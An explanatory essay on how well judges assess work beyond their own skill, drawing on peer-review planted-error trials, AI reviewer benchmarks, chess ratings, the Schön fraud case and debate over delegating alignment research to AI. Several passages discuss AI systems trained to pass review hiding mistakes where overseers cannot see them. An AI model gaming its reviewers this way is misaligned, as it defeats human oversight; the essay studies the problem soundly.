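# What peer review, replication and chess show about judging work better than one's own

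## What does it mean to judge work better than one's own?

People often have to decide whether to rely on work they could not have done themselves. A patient agrees to a surgeon's plan, a manager approves an engineer's design, and an editor trained in one speciality decides whether to publish a paper from another. Artificial intelligence has made such decisions far more common. AI systems now write programs, run experiments and produce mathematics that many of their users could not have produced, and someone still has to decide whether to use the program or publish the result.

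The same problem could arise in AI safety research. Some researchers propose to hand AI much of the work of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes one such plan. Developers would build agents that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and would confirm that the agents are not pursuing a hidden objective. They would then use the agents to build the evidence that each new generation of AI is safe, handing over more of the research as they go. People would have to judge the agents' research at every stage, even though the agents may become better researchers than they are.

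The difficulty of judging work better than one's own is older than AI. People have measured how well judges cope with it in scientific peer review, replication research and chess. Understanding those measurements requires a few terms.

The judge is the person or AI model that assesses a piece of work, such as a peer reviewer assessing a paper. Generation means producing a piece of work, and verification means establishing whether finished work is good. The skill gap is how much more able the producer is than the judge. It can be zero, or negative if the judge is more able, as when a professor reviews a student's first paper.

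Ground truth is an independent fact that shows whether a judgment was right. If an experimenter plants an error in a manuscript, the error is a ground truth, because the experimenter knows it is there. The outcome of repeating a study with new data is another. Often no ground truth is available. In one example from the debate over AI oversight, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part fails. After the product launches and fails, the worker who made one of the connectors still does not know whether it was at fault, and finding out would be a large project of its own. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also identifies the lack of ground truth as the main difficulty of overseeing a smarter AI. A person who can read the record of what a system did and see what is wrong with it has ground truth and can fix the fault, but a smarter system's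 faults may be too subtle for the reader to catch.

### Scoring the judge

Suppose a reviewer gives five papers marks out of ten. The three sound papers get 9, 7 and 4, and the two flawed ones get 6 and 3.

If the reviewer rejects everything below 5, they reject one of the two flawed papers and one of the three sound ones. The detection rate, the share of real flaws that a judge finds, is then 50%, and the false alarm rate, the share of sound items that a judge wrongly calls flawed, is 33%. If the reviewer instead rejects everything below 8, they reject both flawed papers but also two of the three sound ones, so the detection rate rises to 100% and the false alarm rate to 67%. The reviewer has moved the cut-off without learning anything more about the papers. A detection rate therefore means little on its own, since someone who rejected every paper unread would have a detection rate of 100%.

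The AUC ("area under the curve") is a measure that does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that the judge scores a random good item above a random bad one. Three sound papers and two flawed ones make six pairs. The sound paper has the higher mark in five of them, all except the pair where the sound paper has a 4 and the flawed one a 6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A judge who guesses would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge would get 1.

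People who use the work want to know what share of the accepted work is bad. None of these figures gives that share, because it also depends on how much of the submitted work is bad. Suppose a judge with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20% reviews 1,000 papers. If 100 of them are flawed, the judge accepts 30 flawed papers and 720 sound ones, so 4% of the accepted papers are flawed. If 500 are flawed, the same judge, performing equally well, accepts 150 flawed papers and 400 sound ones, so 27% of the accepted papers are flawed.

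### Measuring the skill gap

In most fields a skill gap is a rough affair of job titles, years of training or test scores. Chess has an exact scale. Each player has an Elo rating, a number for playing strength named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system. From two ratings anyone can compute the score that a player should expect per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

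expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. For a player 400 points stronger, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player would score about 91 points on average and the weaker about 9. Equal players expect 0.5 each, a gap of 200 points gives the stronger player 0.76, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

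The formula is about playing, which means generating moves. A player who would score 9 points in a hundred games against a grandmaster may or may not be able to recognize a good move by the grandmaster.

### Is checking easier than doing?

How much a skill gap hampers a judge depends on how hard it is to check work compared with producing it, and two alignment researchers have come to represent opposite views on this. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, holds that evaluating work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field, including research. Defenders of this view give many examples. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they couldn't have come up with. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena takes a physicist far less effort than inventing it took. A buyer can test a chip by running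 programs on it.

The clearest example comes from arithmetic. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematician John Cook (2024) imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook applies the point to generative AI, arguing that people can tolerate frequent errors when checking an answer is that much easier than producing it.

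John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, thinks the examples prove less than they seem to. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the intuition that verification is easier than generation to the question of whether P equals NP. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, so that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. But this belief is only about problems in NP, so it amounts to the claim that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim".

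He then gives a problem in which verification is harder than generation. Any beginner can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, because one line that prints a word is enough. But there is no general method for establishing whether a program halts.

A short argument that goes back to Alan Turing shows that no checker can always determine correctly whether a program halts on a given input. Suppose there were such a checker. Then a programmer could write a second program that takes the text of any program, runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite: it loops forever if the checker outputs "halts" and stops if the checker outputs "does not halt". When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker outputs, so the checker is wrong.

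Nobody disputes Turing's proof, but people disagree about how it bears on judging work. It shows that no checker can tell for every possible program whether it halts, whereas a judge has only one program to assess and can reject it. A program without loops or recursive calls, for example, clearly halts. A commenter on Wentworth's post compared this to asking a worker for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the worker makes a twelve-inch pile, anybody can see that it is tall enough. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the judge can instead say "could you make it taller?" Similarly, a judge who cannot tell whether a program halts can ask for a simpler one.

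The reply was that borderline cases are less of a worry than work that fools the judge. A producer who is trying to get past the judge will look for such work, and the judge will not send it back.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, raised a more formal objection. For a given yes-or-no problem, if any sound and complete method of proof is allowed, verification cannot be harder than generation, because the verifier can ignore the proof that comes with the claim, run the producer's own algorithm, and see whether it finds a proof. This is correct, but it helps little when the judge is less skilled than the producer, because such a judge does not have the producer's algorithm and cannot redo the work.

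Another commenter thought semiprimes, the products of two primes, would be a better example. Making one takes a single multiplication, but someone given only the number must in effect factor it to tell whether it is a semiprime, a task Cook describes as practically impossible. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check is quick. Semiprimes can therefore support either side's case, depending on what the producer supplies with the work. Several of Wentworth's critics made much the same point about the halting example, saying that to verify, in the theory of NP, is to check a proof, and that his imaginary producer never offered one.

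Checking work can be easier than producing it and still be hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano intuitively believes verification is generally easy in some sense, not just easier than generation. If Wentworth believed that, he adds, delegating alignment research to AI would make total sense to him. Critics of the essay replied that the claim had only ever been comparative. Both readings matter to a judge. If a proof took one specialist a thousand hours to find and would take another fifty hours to check, it is far easier to check than to find, but a lay reader with a free afternoon still couldn't check it.

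### The everyday record, and hidden flaws

Some participants thought complexity theory was irrelevant. One wrote that most people's intuitions come from ordinary experience, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and a user can tell that a program is useful without being able to write it. Someone objected that reviewing is easier only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that if missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that for handing work to an AI it is enough that fraud has a "meaningful probability" of being caught.

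Both sides accept that judges miss things. In terms of the measures above, they disagree about how high the detection rate must be for delegation to work, and the answer surely varies with the task. A firm that uses AI to write routine programs can tolerate a reviewer who overlooks some bugs, but even one overlooked flaw in the case for releasing a dangerous system could cause serious harm.

Wentworth's side also offers an explanation for why checking seems easy in everyday experience. People outsource tasks whose results they can check, because those are the ones they can safely pay someone else to do. The successes are easy to see, while work that nobody can check mostly stays undone or unexamined. If that is right, a long list of fields in which checking is easy is a biased sample.

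A different worry is that people are too easily convinced that a plan is sound. One participant raised it in the forum thread on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike to have AI do alignment research. Citing the history of philosophy and cryptography, the participant argued that people fall for informal arguments "that look good but contain hidden flaws". Someone replied that recognising a good cipher is obviously easier than inventing one. The first participant guessed that designing AES, the encryption standard used across the internet, took perhaps a tenth as much work as learning to tell good ciphers from bad ones, which included discovering the attacks a good cipher must withstand. The participant added that nobody yet knows how to prove AES secure.

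The AES figure is a guess, but it points to work that the everyday examples leave out. A reviewer who spends a day on a paper relies on years of earlier work on what to look for. In a field where nobody has yet done that work, a day is a poor measure of the effort verification takes.

Work can also have hidden flaws when nobody is trying to deceive. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Checking is supposed to be easiest in mathematics, yet mathematicians accepted the proof until Percy Heawood found the gap in 1890.

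Judging is harder when the producer aims for the judge's approval. One participant in Leike's thread illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose that, among all documents of a certain length, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising ones has one chance in 2^100 of picking a correct one. A good objection is that the same calculation applies to human authors, yet their proposals are not almost all persuasive nonsense. The calculation leaves out that human authors mostly try to be right. It does show that selecting proposals because they look good cannot by itself make them correct. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has the same mechanism in mind when it warns that, if training rewards agents for passing review, their remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that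 reviewers are least likely to catch.

More time may help the judge. One defender of delegation conceded that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but thought that doing good work soon becomes easier when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics are pointing out holes. Leike's position in the thread is more guarded than the slogan. He thinks it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad proposal. False alarms, where they reject a good proposal, would matter much less than missing a bad one, since a developer can always use more computing power to generate other proposals.

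Leike's remedy is to give the judge a second AI. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he considers a model that writes an entire code base. People are not good at finding all the bugs in code, but if another model points to a possible bug, a person can check it much more easily than they could have found it unprompted. A commenter under Wentworth's post observed that the difficulty is knowing when to stop. Confirming that no flaws are left is harder than confirming a reported one, so a judge who fixes each flaw and asks for the next never knows that the work is safe.

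### Tasks that are easy to check

Wentworth's complaint about selection raises the question of which tasks are easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei roughly orders tasks by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. He is interested in training, because a developer can train a model by trial and error on any task for which a computer can score the attempts. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Sudoku is slow to solve and trivial to check, and the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

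The Instagram example is weaker than it seems, because the same program can be easy to check for one property and very hard to check for another. A layperson can see that the pages load, but not whether an intruder could read the private messages.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a programming exercise. The judge then needs much less skill, because the person who wrote the key or tests has already supplied it.

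He concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He gives five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality rather than only passed or failed. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests large numbers of solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons.

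If Wei is right, AI will pull furthest ahead of people on tasks that are easy to check, which is good news for the people judging those tasks. It also strengthens Wentworth's complaint. Wei notes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet his first four conditions, and that tests which did not would have struggled to become popular. So the best-known measurements of AI ability come from tasks that are easy to check, while research ranges from easy to hard to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most hopeful about the parts of research that experiments or formal methods can check. It suggests doing a great deal of that work first and using it to help with the conceptual part, where neither method is available.

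### What a record has to contain

Argument alone is unlikely to end this dispute, because people would not notice a flaw that they cannot recognise. This problem came up under Wentworth's post, where a critic asked for a program with a security hole so subtle that people cannot recognise it even after somebody points it out. The critic had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and had found that lay readers could grasp the tricks fairly quickly once told. Someone replied that failing to see unrecognisable flaws is weak evidence that they are rare, because people would miss them even if they were common, and offered jury trials as indirect evidence. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that a lawyer can expose a hole in the other side's case and leave an ordinary juror unable to see it. But someone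 else pointed out that juries can also go wrong because the court explained the rules badly or the jurors ignored them.

The critic's solution was to use cases where ground truth is available. If two people disagree about whether a piece of software has a security hole, one of them can attack it and see. The human records need ground truth too, because the judges' confidence and their agreement with one another cannot settle whether they were right. A record bears on the dispute if it has a judge who gave a verdict, a known skill gap between that judge and the producer, and a ground truth that the judge could not see at the time. Few records have all three. Trials with planted errors have the judge and the ground truth, but the gap between reviewer and author is usually small and seldom measured. Computer-checked proofs have a ground truth that holds however wide the gap is. Chess comes closest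 to having all three, since each player has a rating and engines far stronger than any human can show which move was better.

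## How many planted errors do peer reviewers find?

When a researcher submits a paper to a journal, the editor sends it to a few researchers who know the subject. They comment on its faults and recommend whether to publish it. In a planted-error trial, an experimenter puts known flaws into a manuscript, sends it to many reviewers and counts how many of the flaws each one reports.

The reviewers in these trials are roughly the authors' equals. The experimenters chose errors that a competent reviewer should catch, and did not try to hide them as a fraudster would. The trials therefore show how much judges miss even when the person whose work they are judging is no more able than they are.

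### Three trials in medicine

Fiona Godlee, an editor at the medical journal BMJ, and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses to it. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 replied. According to their abstract in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), the median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. The team, which published the trial in full in 1998, mainly wanted to test two popular reforms: hiding the authors' names from reviewers and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither significantly affected the number of weaknesses reviewers found.

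For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fake paper with ten major and thirteen minor errors. It described a trial in which an injection of propranolol, a heart drug, supposedly relieved migraine. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, and 203 replied. On average, these reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. Some 68% of them did not realise that the results did not support the conclusion.

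The BMJ later ran a larger trial with 607 of its reviewers. The experimenters took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Every reviewer was due to get all three papers over a period of months. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported the results in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

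Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so some reviewers found hardly any and others found five or more. The later averages also come from a slightly better group, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

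Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide which patients get which treatment. If something else influences the choice, the groups may differ from the start. Reviewers of such trials learn to check for this early on, yet many missed it. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warned editors in particular against relying on reviewers to catch errors related to a study's context.

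### What changes the count

The BMJ trial also tested training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received exercises to do at home, and a control group had no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a modest gain that soon faded. On the second paper, the control group found 2.13 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14. On the third, about six months later, the averages were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37, and the differences were no longer significant once the team adjusted for how well the reviewers did at the start. Most of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

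Training had a more lasting effect on what the reviewers recommended. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group, and on the third it was 91% compared with 74%. Rejection was the right answer, because the papers were so bad, but the self-taught group was still recommending it more often after its lead in finding errors had shrunk. The group may have become better at telling bad papers from good ones, or it may just have become stricter, like the reviewer who rejects everything below 8 instead of everything below 5. We can't tell which from this trial, because every paper in it was bad.

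Later trials have found similar results. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Longer training could help more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. People who choose such training may differ in other ways, but the skill could plausibly take years to learn rather than a day.

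The result of a study also affects how many errors reviewers find in it. Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report. The versions had identical methods sections, but one reported a positive result and the other reported no difference between the treatments. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers found fewer errors in the positive version, gave its methods higher marks, and were more likely to recommend it for publication.

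Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, and 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. Both versions contained the same errors, and reviewers were assigned to them at random, so a difference in skill cannot explain this. Presumably reviewers look harder at a paper when its result disappoints them, or relax when it pleases them, so how many errors they find depends partly on how much they want to believe the work.

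### Do reviewers stop early?

The main objection to all these counts is that a reviewer who has found enough errors to reject a paper may not bother to list the rest. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, did this with a paper from the BMJ that contained eight planted errors, not knowing that it was part of an experiment. Years later, she described her response in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never asked. She was sure that many others would also have fired off a quick paragraph "to hole the paper below the waterline" and gone back to their day jobs.

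Counting errors may understate what reviewers can do. An editor needs to know whether to publish a paper, and three fatal flaws are as good a reason to reject it as eight. Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to recommend rejecting a paper.

The reviewers who recommended rejection reported the most errors. They should have reported the fewest if the counts were low mainly because reviewers stopped looking once they had decided to reject the paper. In Baxt's trial, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. The BMJ reviewers showed the same pattern.

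Stopping early may therefore explain some of what the rejecting reviewers left out, and their real detection rate could be well above 39%. It does not explain what the other reviewers left out. In the BMJ trial, 30% of the reviewers who stayed beyond the first paper had not recommended rejecting it, and neither had 42% of those who dropped out. Not all of them wanted to accept it, since they could also ask for major revisions, but they did not think its nine major errors put it beyond repair. The results of Emerson's trial are also hard to explain this way, because nearly all of its reviewers recommended publication and still found less than one error each.

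Greenhalgh's point does make reviewers look much better at stopping terrible papers. Roughly three quarters of the untrained BMJ reviewers recommended rejecting the second and third papers, although they reported less than a third of the errors. But a paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to find one. Suppose that a reviewer has a 29% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others. The chance of spotting at least one of the nine is then 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%, compared with 29% for a paper with a single major error. The real errors were not equally hard to find, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why reviewers who reject very bad papers may still miss the one serious flaw in a good paper. Schroter and colleagues noted that the BMJ would not usually send its reviewers papers as poor as these.

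Another weakness of the rejection rates is that none of the three medical trials measured how many reviewers would have rejected the same paper without the errors.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin et al., 2015), Graham Cole, a cardiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues avoided this problem by using a published paper that was already full of mistakes. The paper reported a trial of stem cells for heart failure and had survived peer review, published criticism and a second statistical review. The team asked 260 people to examine its tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The readers didn't have to give a verdict on the paper, so they had no reason to stop after finding three discrepancies.

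The average reader missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies. About 62% of readers found none, while the best found 26. The discrepancy that readers noticed most often was a difference between the two groups of patients at the start of the trial, and 82% missed it. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

Many of these mistakes took only arithmetic to find. In a group of 200 patients, each patient is 0.5%, so the 18.1% in one table was impossible. Another table listed a drop of 29.3 for a measurement that went from 1,546 to 1,539. The readers could do this arithmetic, but they mostly did not check the numbers. When the team asked them afterwards what they had been looking at, only 30% described searching both main tables for discrepancies. Many had been comparing the two patient groups or thinking about the conclusions.

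Half of the readers were medical students, and among those who recorded their time, the typical reader spent 20 minutes. Readers who had published research and spent at least that long still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

The readers did much better once the team showed them the problems. After they handed in their answers, the team gave them a copy with the discrepancies marked and asked whether the paper's conclusion was correct. Only 22% of those who answered thought it was. This fits Leike's point that confirming flaws is easier than finding them. The test is weak, though, because the readers may have taken the team's word for some of the discrepancies.

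*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study of natural flaws, in which reviewers of real randomised trials identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. That share falls between Cole's figure and those of the planted-error trials.

### AI reviewers

Several research groups have given AI systems the same kind of test. The better systems usually find between half and four fifths of the planted errors, though the rate depends heavily on the kind of error.

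To count mistakes in published AI research, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5. One copy lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and a second copy tries to remove false reports. To measure the detection rate, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five of its own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics, at 67%, and worst on references to the wrong equation, table or figure, at 54%.

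The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on AI, used a more elaborate AI reviewer for its 2026 edition. The system examines a paper in stages, each looking for a different kind of problem, then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. A model given a single instruction to write a review reported 43% of the errors, while the full system reported 64%. The full system did best on errors of correctness, reporting 76%, and worst on errors in claims about a paper's significance, reporting 45%. The stage that checks significance had found 53% of those errors, so some flaws the system found were left out of the final review, as happened with Greenhalgh's letter.

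Logical errors seem even harder to find, at least for small models. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to investigate a paper step by step and log the claims it had yet to verify. It found 27% of the planted logical errors, while the best of the systems they compared it with found 21%.

Missing information can be hard for reviewers to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found almost all of the first set, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting a sentence instead of inserting a mistake. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then caught 71 of the 100, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. For instance, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions.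 Without it, a reader should wonder whether the researchers had run many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no system raised this question.

A larger test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, covered two fields and graded the errors by severity. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning. A subtle error might be a flipped sign in a minor term of an equation, and a blatant one a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. They compared twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, runs code to check numbers, and must fetch the papers that an author cites. The two best performers had these detection rates:

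| Field and reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Machine learning, Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, probably because a paper that misquotes another can still look consistent. Fetching the cited paper helped a great deal in astrophysics but not in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew the machine learning literature.

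The reviewer's instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. The GPT-5.5 in the table had 978 lines of instructions. Given only one sentence asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With the long instructions, Opus 4.7 rose to 53% and Gemini to 37%, while GPT-5.5 barely changed. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, went from 29% to 61% with the same tools. Under the short instruction it read the paper and replied, and under the long one it also wrote 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers. It could also have downloaded the cited papers, but never did. Cole's readers also could have done the sums but mostly did not.

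These detection rates should be read alongside a rate of false accusations, which Litvak did not measure. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers, about 51 each, and nobody checked how many were right apart from those counted as detections. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 mistakes that their system had reported in published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. Most of the 263 were minor, but all the papers had passed peer review, so either reviewers had missed the mistakes or authors had failed to correct them.

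Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered papers. For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A panel of AI models made these judgments, with automatic checks for some errors. People checked the scoring on only one paper, and only for planted errors.

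Both groups measured the share of complaints that were wrong, rather than a false alarm rate, which is the share of papers wrongly flagged. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, around seven per paper, and only three of the complaints were clearly false. Bianchi's checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 published papers it examined. An editor who rejected every paper with a complaint against it would publish almost nothing, even though most of the complaints are fair. Editors need to know which flaws are serious, and people and AI only partly agree about that. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker called 76 potentially substantive and the human experts called 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

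### Pooling different reviewers

Reviewers who miss different errors find more together than any one of them finds alone. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 errors, but all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from differences between the systems. Refine.ink, a commercial tool that caught only 57 errors on its own, added the most to what GPT-5.5 had found. An editor should therefore choose a second reviewer more for catching errors the first misses than for having the highest score.

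The pool still missed seven errors. If the systems' misses had been independent, the pool would almost certainly have caught every error, so the systems must tend to miss some of the same ones. Reading the pooled comments would also take a lot of work. The eleven systems that Litvak ranks made 3,641 comments on ten papers. Many must have been duplicates, and pooling adds false complaints as well as true ones, so someone would have to sort through them to find the 93 that matched planted errors.

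Zubeldia and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They compared Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with specialised checks, to GPT-5.5 with the long instructions. Skepthical won by nine percentage points in astrophysics and lost by four in machine learning, where the difference was not significant. When they gave GPT-5.5 a shorter version of the instructions, Skepthical's lead in astrophysics shrank to less than two points. Litvak scored pooled systems more generously, counting an error as caught if any system had mentioned it, whereas Skepthical had to condense its findings into one report.

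People can also pool what they find. Cole's team had spent a long time on the stem-cell paper and knew of 37 discrepancies before the study began. Most of the readers found nothing, but the others found two discrepancies that the team had missed.

### Comparing people with AI

These tests don't show that AI is more than twice as good as human reviewers at finding errors, even though the AI systems found 60% to 80% and the humans 30%. The experimenters decided how hard to make the errors, and they used different standards. Litvak threw out his first set because it was too easy for the models. They would have scored nearly 100 on it, so their 71 on the second set partly reflects how subtle he chose to make those errors. The errors also came from different fields. Finding a flipped sign in an astrophysics paper takes different knowledge from finding a biased randomisation in a medical trial,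 and nobody has established which is harder.

The human and AI reviewers also had different tasks. The BMJ asked unpaid reviewers for an opinion on a paper, and they spent just under two hours on it, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled the results of several trials. They had good reason to report only the worst problems. An AI system can produce fifty comments in minutes, and every extra comment is another chance to match a planted error. Stopping early therefore lowers the human counts far more than the AI ones. The models in these tests date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so the AI figures already understate what current models could do.

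A fair comparison would give people and AI the same papers, with and without planted errors, and score their reports the same way. None of these groups did that. The AAAI conference came closest because people and AI reviewed the same papers, but it collected opinions instead of measuring detection rates. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one labelled AI review and at least two reviews from people. The AI reviews cost less than a dollar each and included no score or recommendation.

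Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and members of the programme committee, which reviews the papers and decides which to accept, and received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

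Some of the preference for AI reviews may come from who answered. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews, which could get their papers rejected, but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, which carried no score. The preference was stronger among authors than among committee members. Ratings also depend on what respondents noticed, since a respondent who has overlooked a flaw will not mark a review down for missing it.

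The committee members' answers suggest that people and AI notice different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

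## Why does fraud pass peer review, and what catches it?

An honest error often leaves a trace in a paper because the author did not know to hide it. For example, percentages may not add up, or the conclusion may not match the table. Someone who invents a result knows what is wrong with it and can write the paper to hide the problem. They also know what reviewers expect of a good result and can choose numbers to match.

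Reviewers are poorly placed to notice fraud. They usually see a finished report with graphs and averages, not the individual measurements or answers behind them. They also assume that the experiment happened. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, defended this assumption in Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), arguing that once referees admit the possibility of fraud, it becomes nearly impossible for them to evaluate a paper.

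### Schön's graphs

Levy was responding to the case of Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, Lucent's research arm. Around 2000, Schön and his colleagues began reporting that they could make organic materials act as superconductors, lasers and even single-molecule transistors. *Nature* and other journals published the papers. Their referees could read how Schön said he had made his devices, but they could not know that hardly anyone had watched him do it. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) found in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that he had done nearly all the work alone and that no colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results.

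Researchers at other laboratories tried to repeat the experiments and failed, but wondered whether the technique was simply very hard to master. Bell Labs managers heard of problems in autumn 2001 and blamed them on sloppy record-keeping. In spring 2002, about two years after the first celebrated results, physicists inside and outside the company pointed out that figures in different papers looked suspiciously alike. Bell Labs set up a committee, which examined 24 allegations about 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 of the 24. The company fired Schön and wrote to the eight journals that had published the compromised papers.

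The committee could not check the raw data, because Schön had deleted nearly all of it, and no working devices were left. But it had early drafts of some papers, and the files still contained the numbers behind the graphs. One graph showed the electrical resistance of a plastic at several densities of electric charge. When the committee divided one curve by 3.96, the result matched another curve at every point but one. Two real measurements would not agree like this, because each has its own random noise. Another paper reported results so regular that Schön would have needed 5,000 measurements to get them. In a third, part of a curve came from a mathematical formula. Schön told the committee he had felt that "a smoother curve would look much better".

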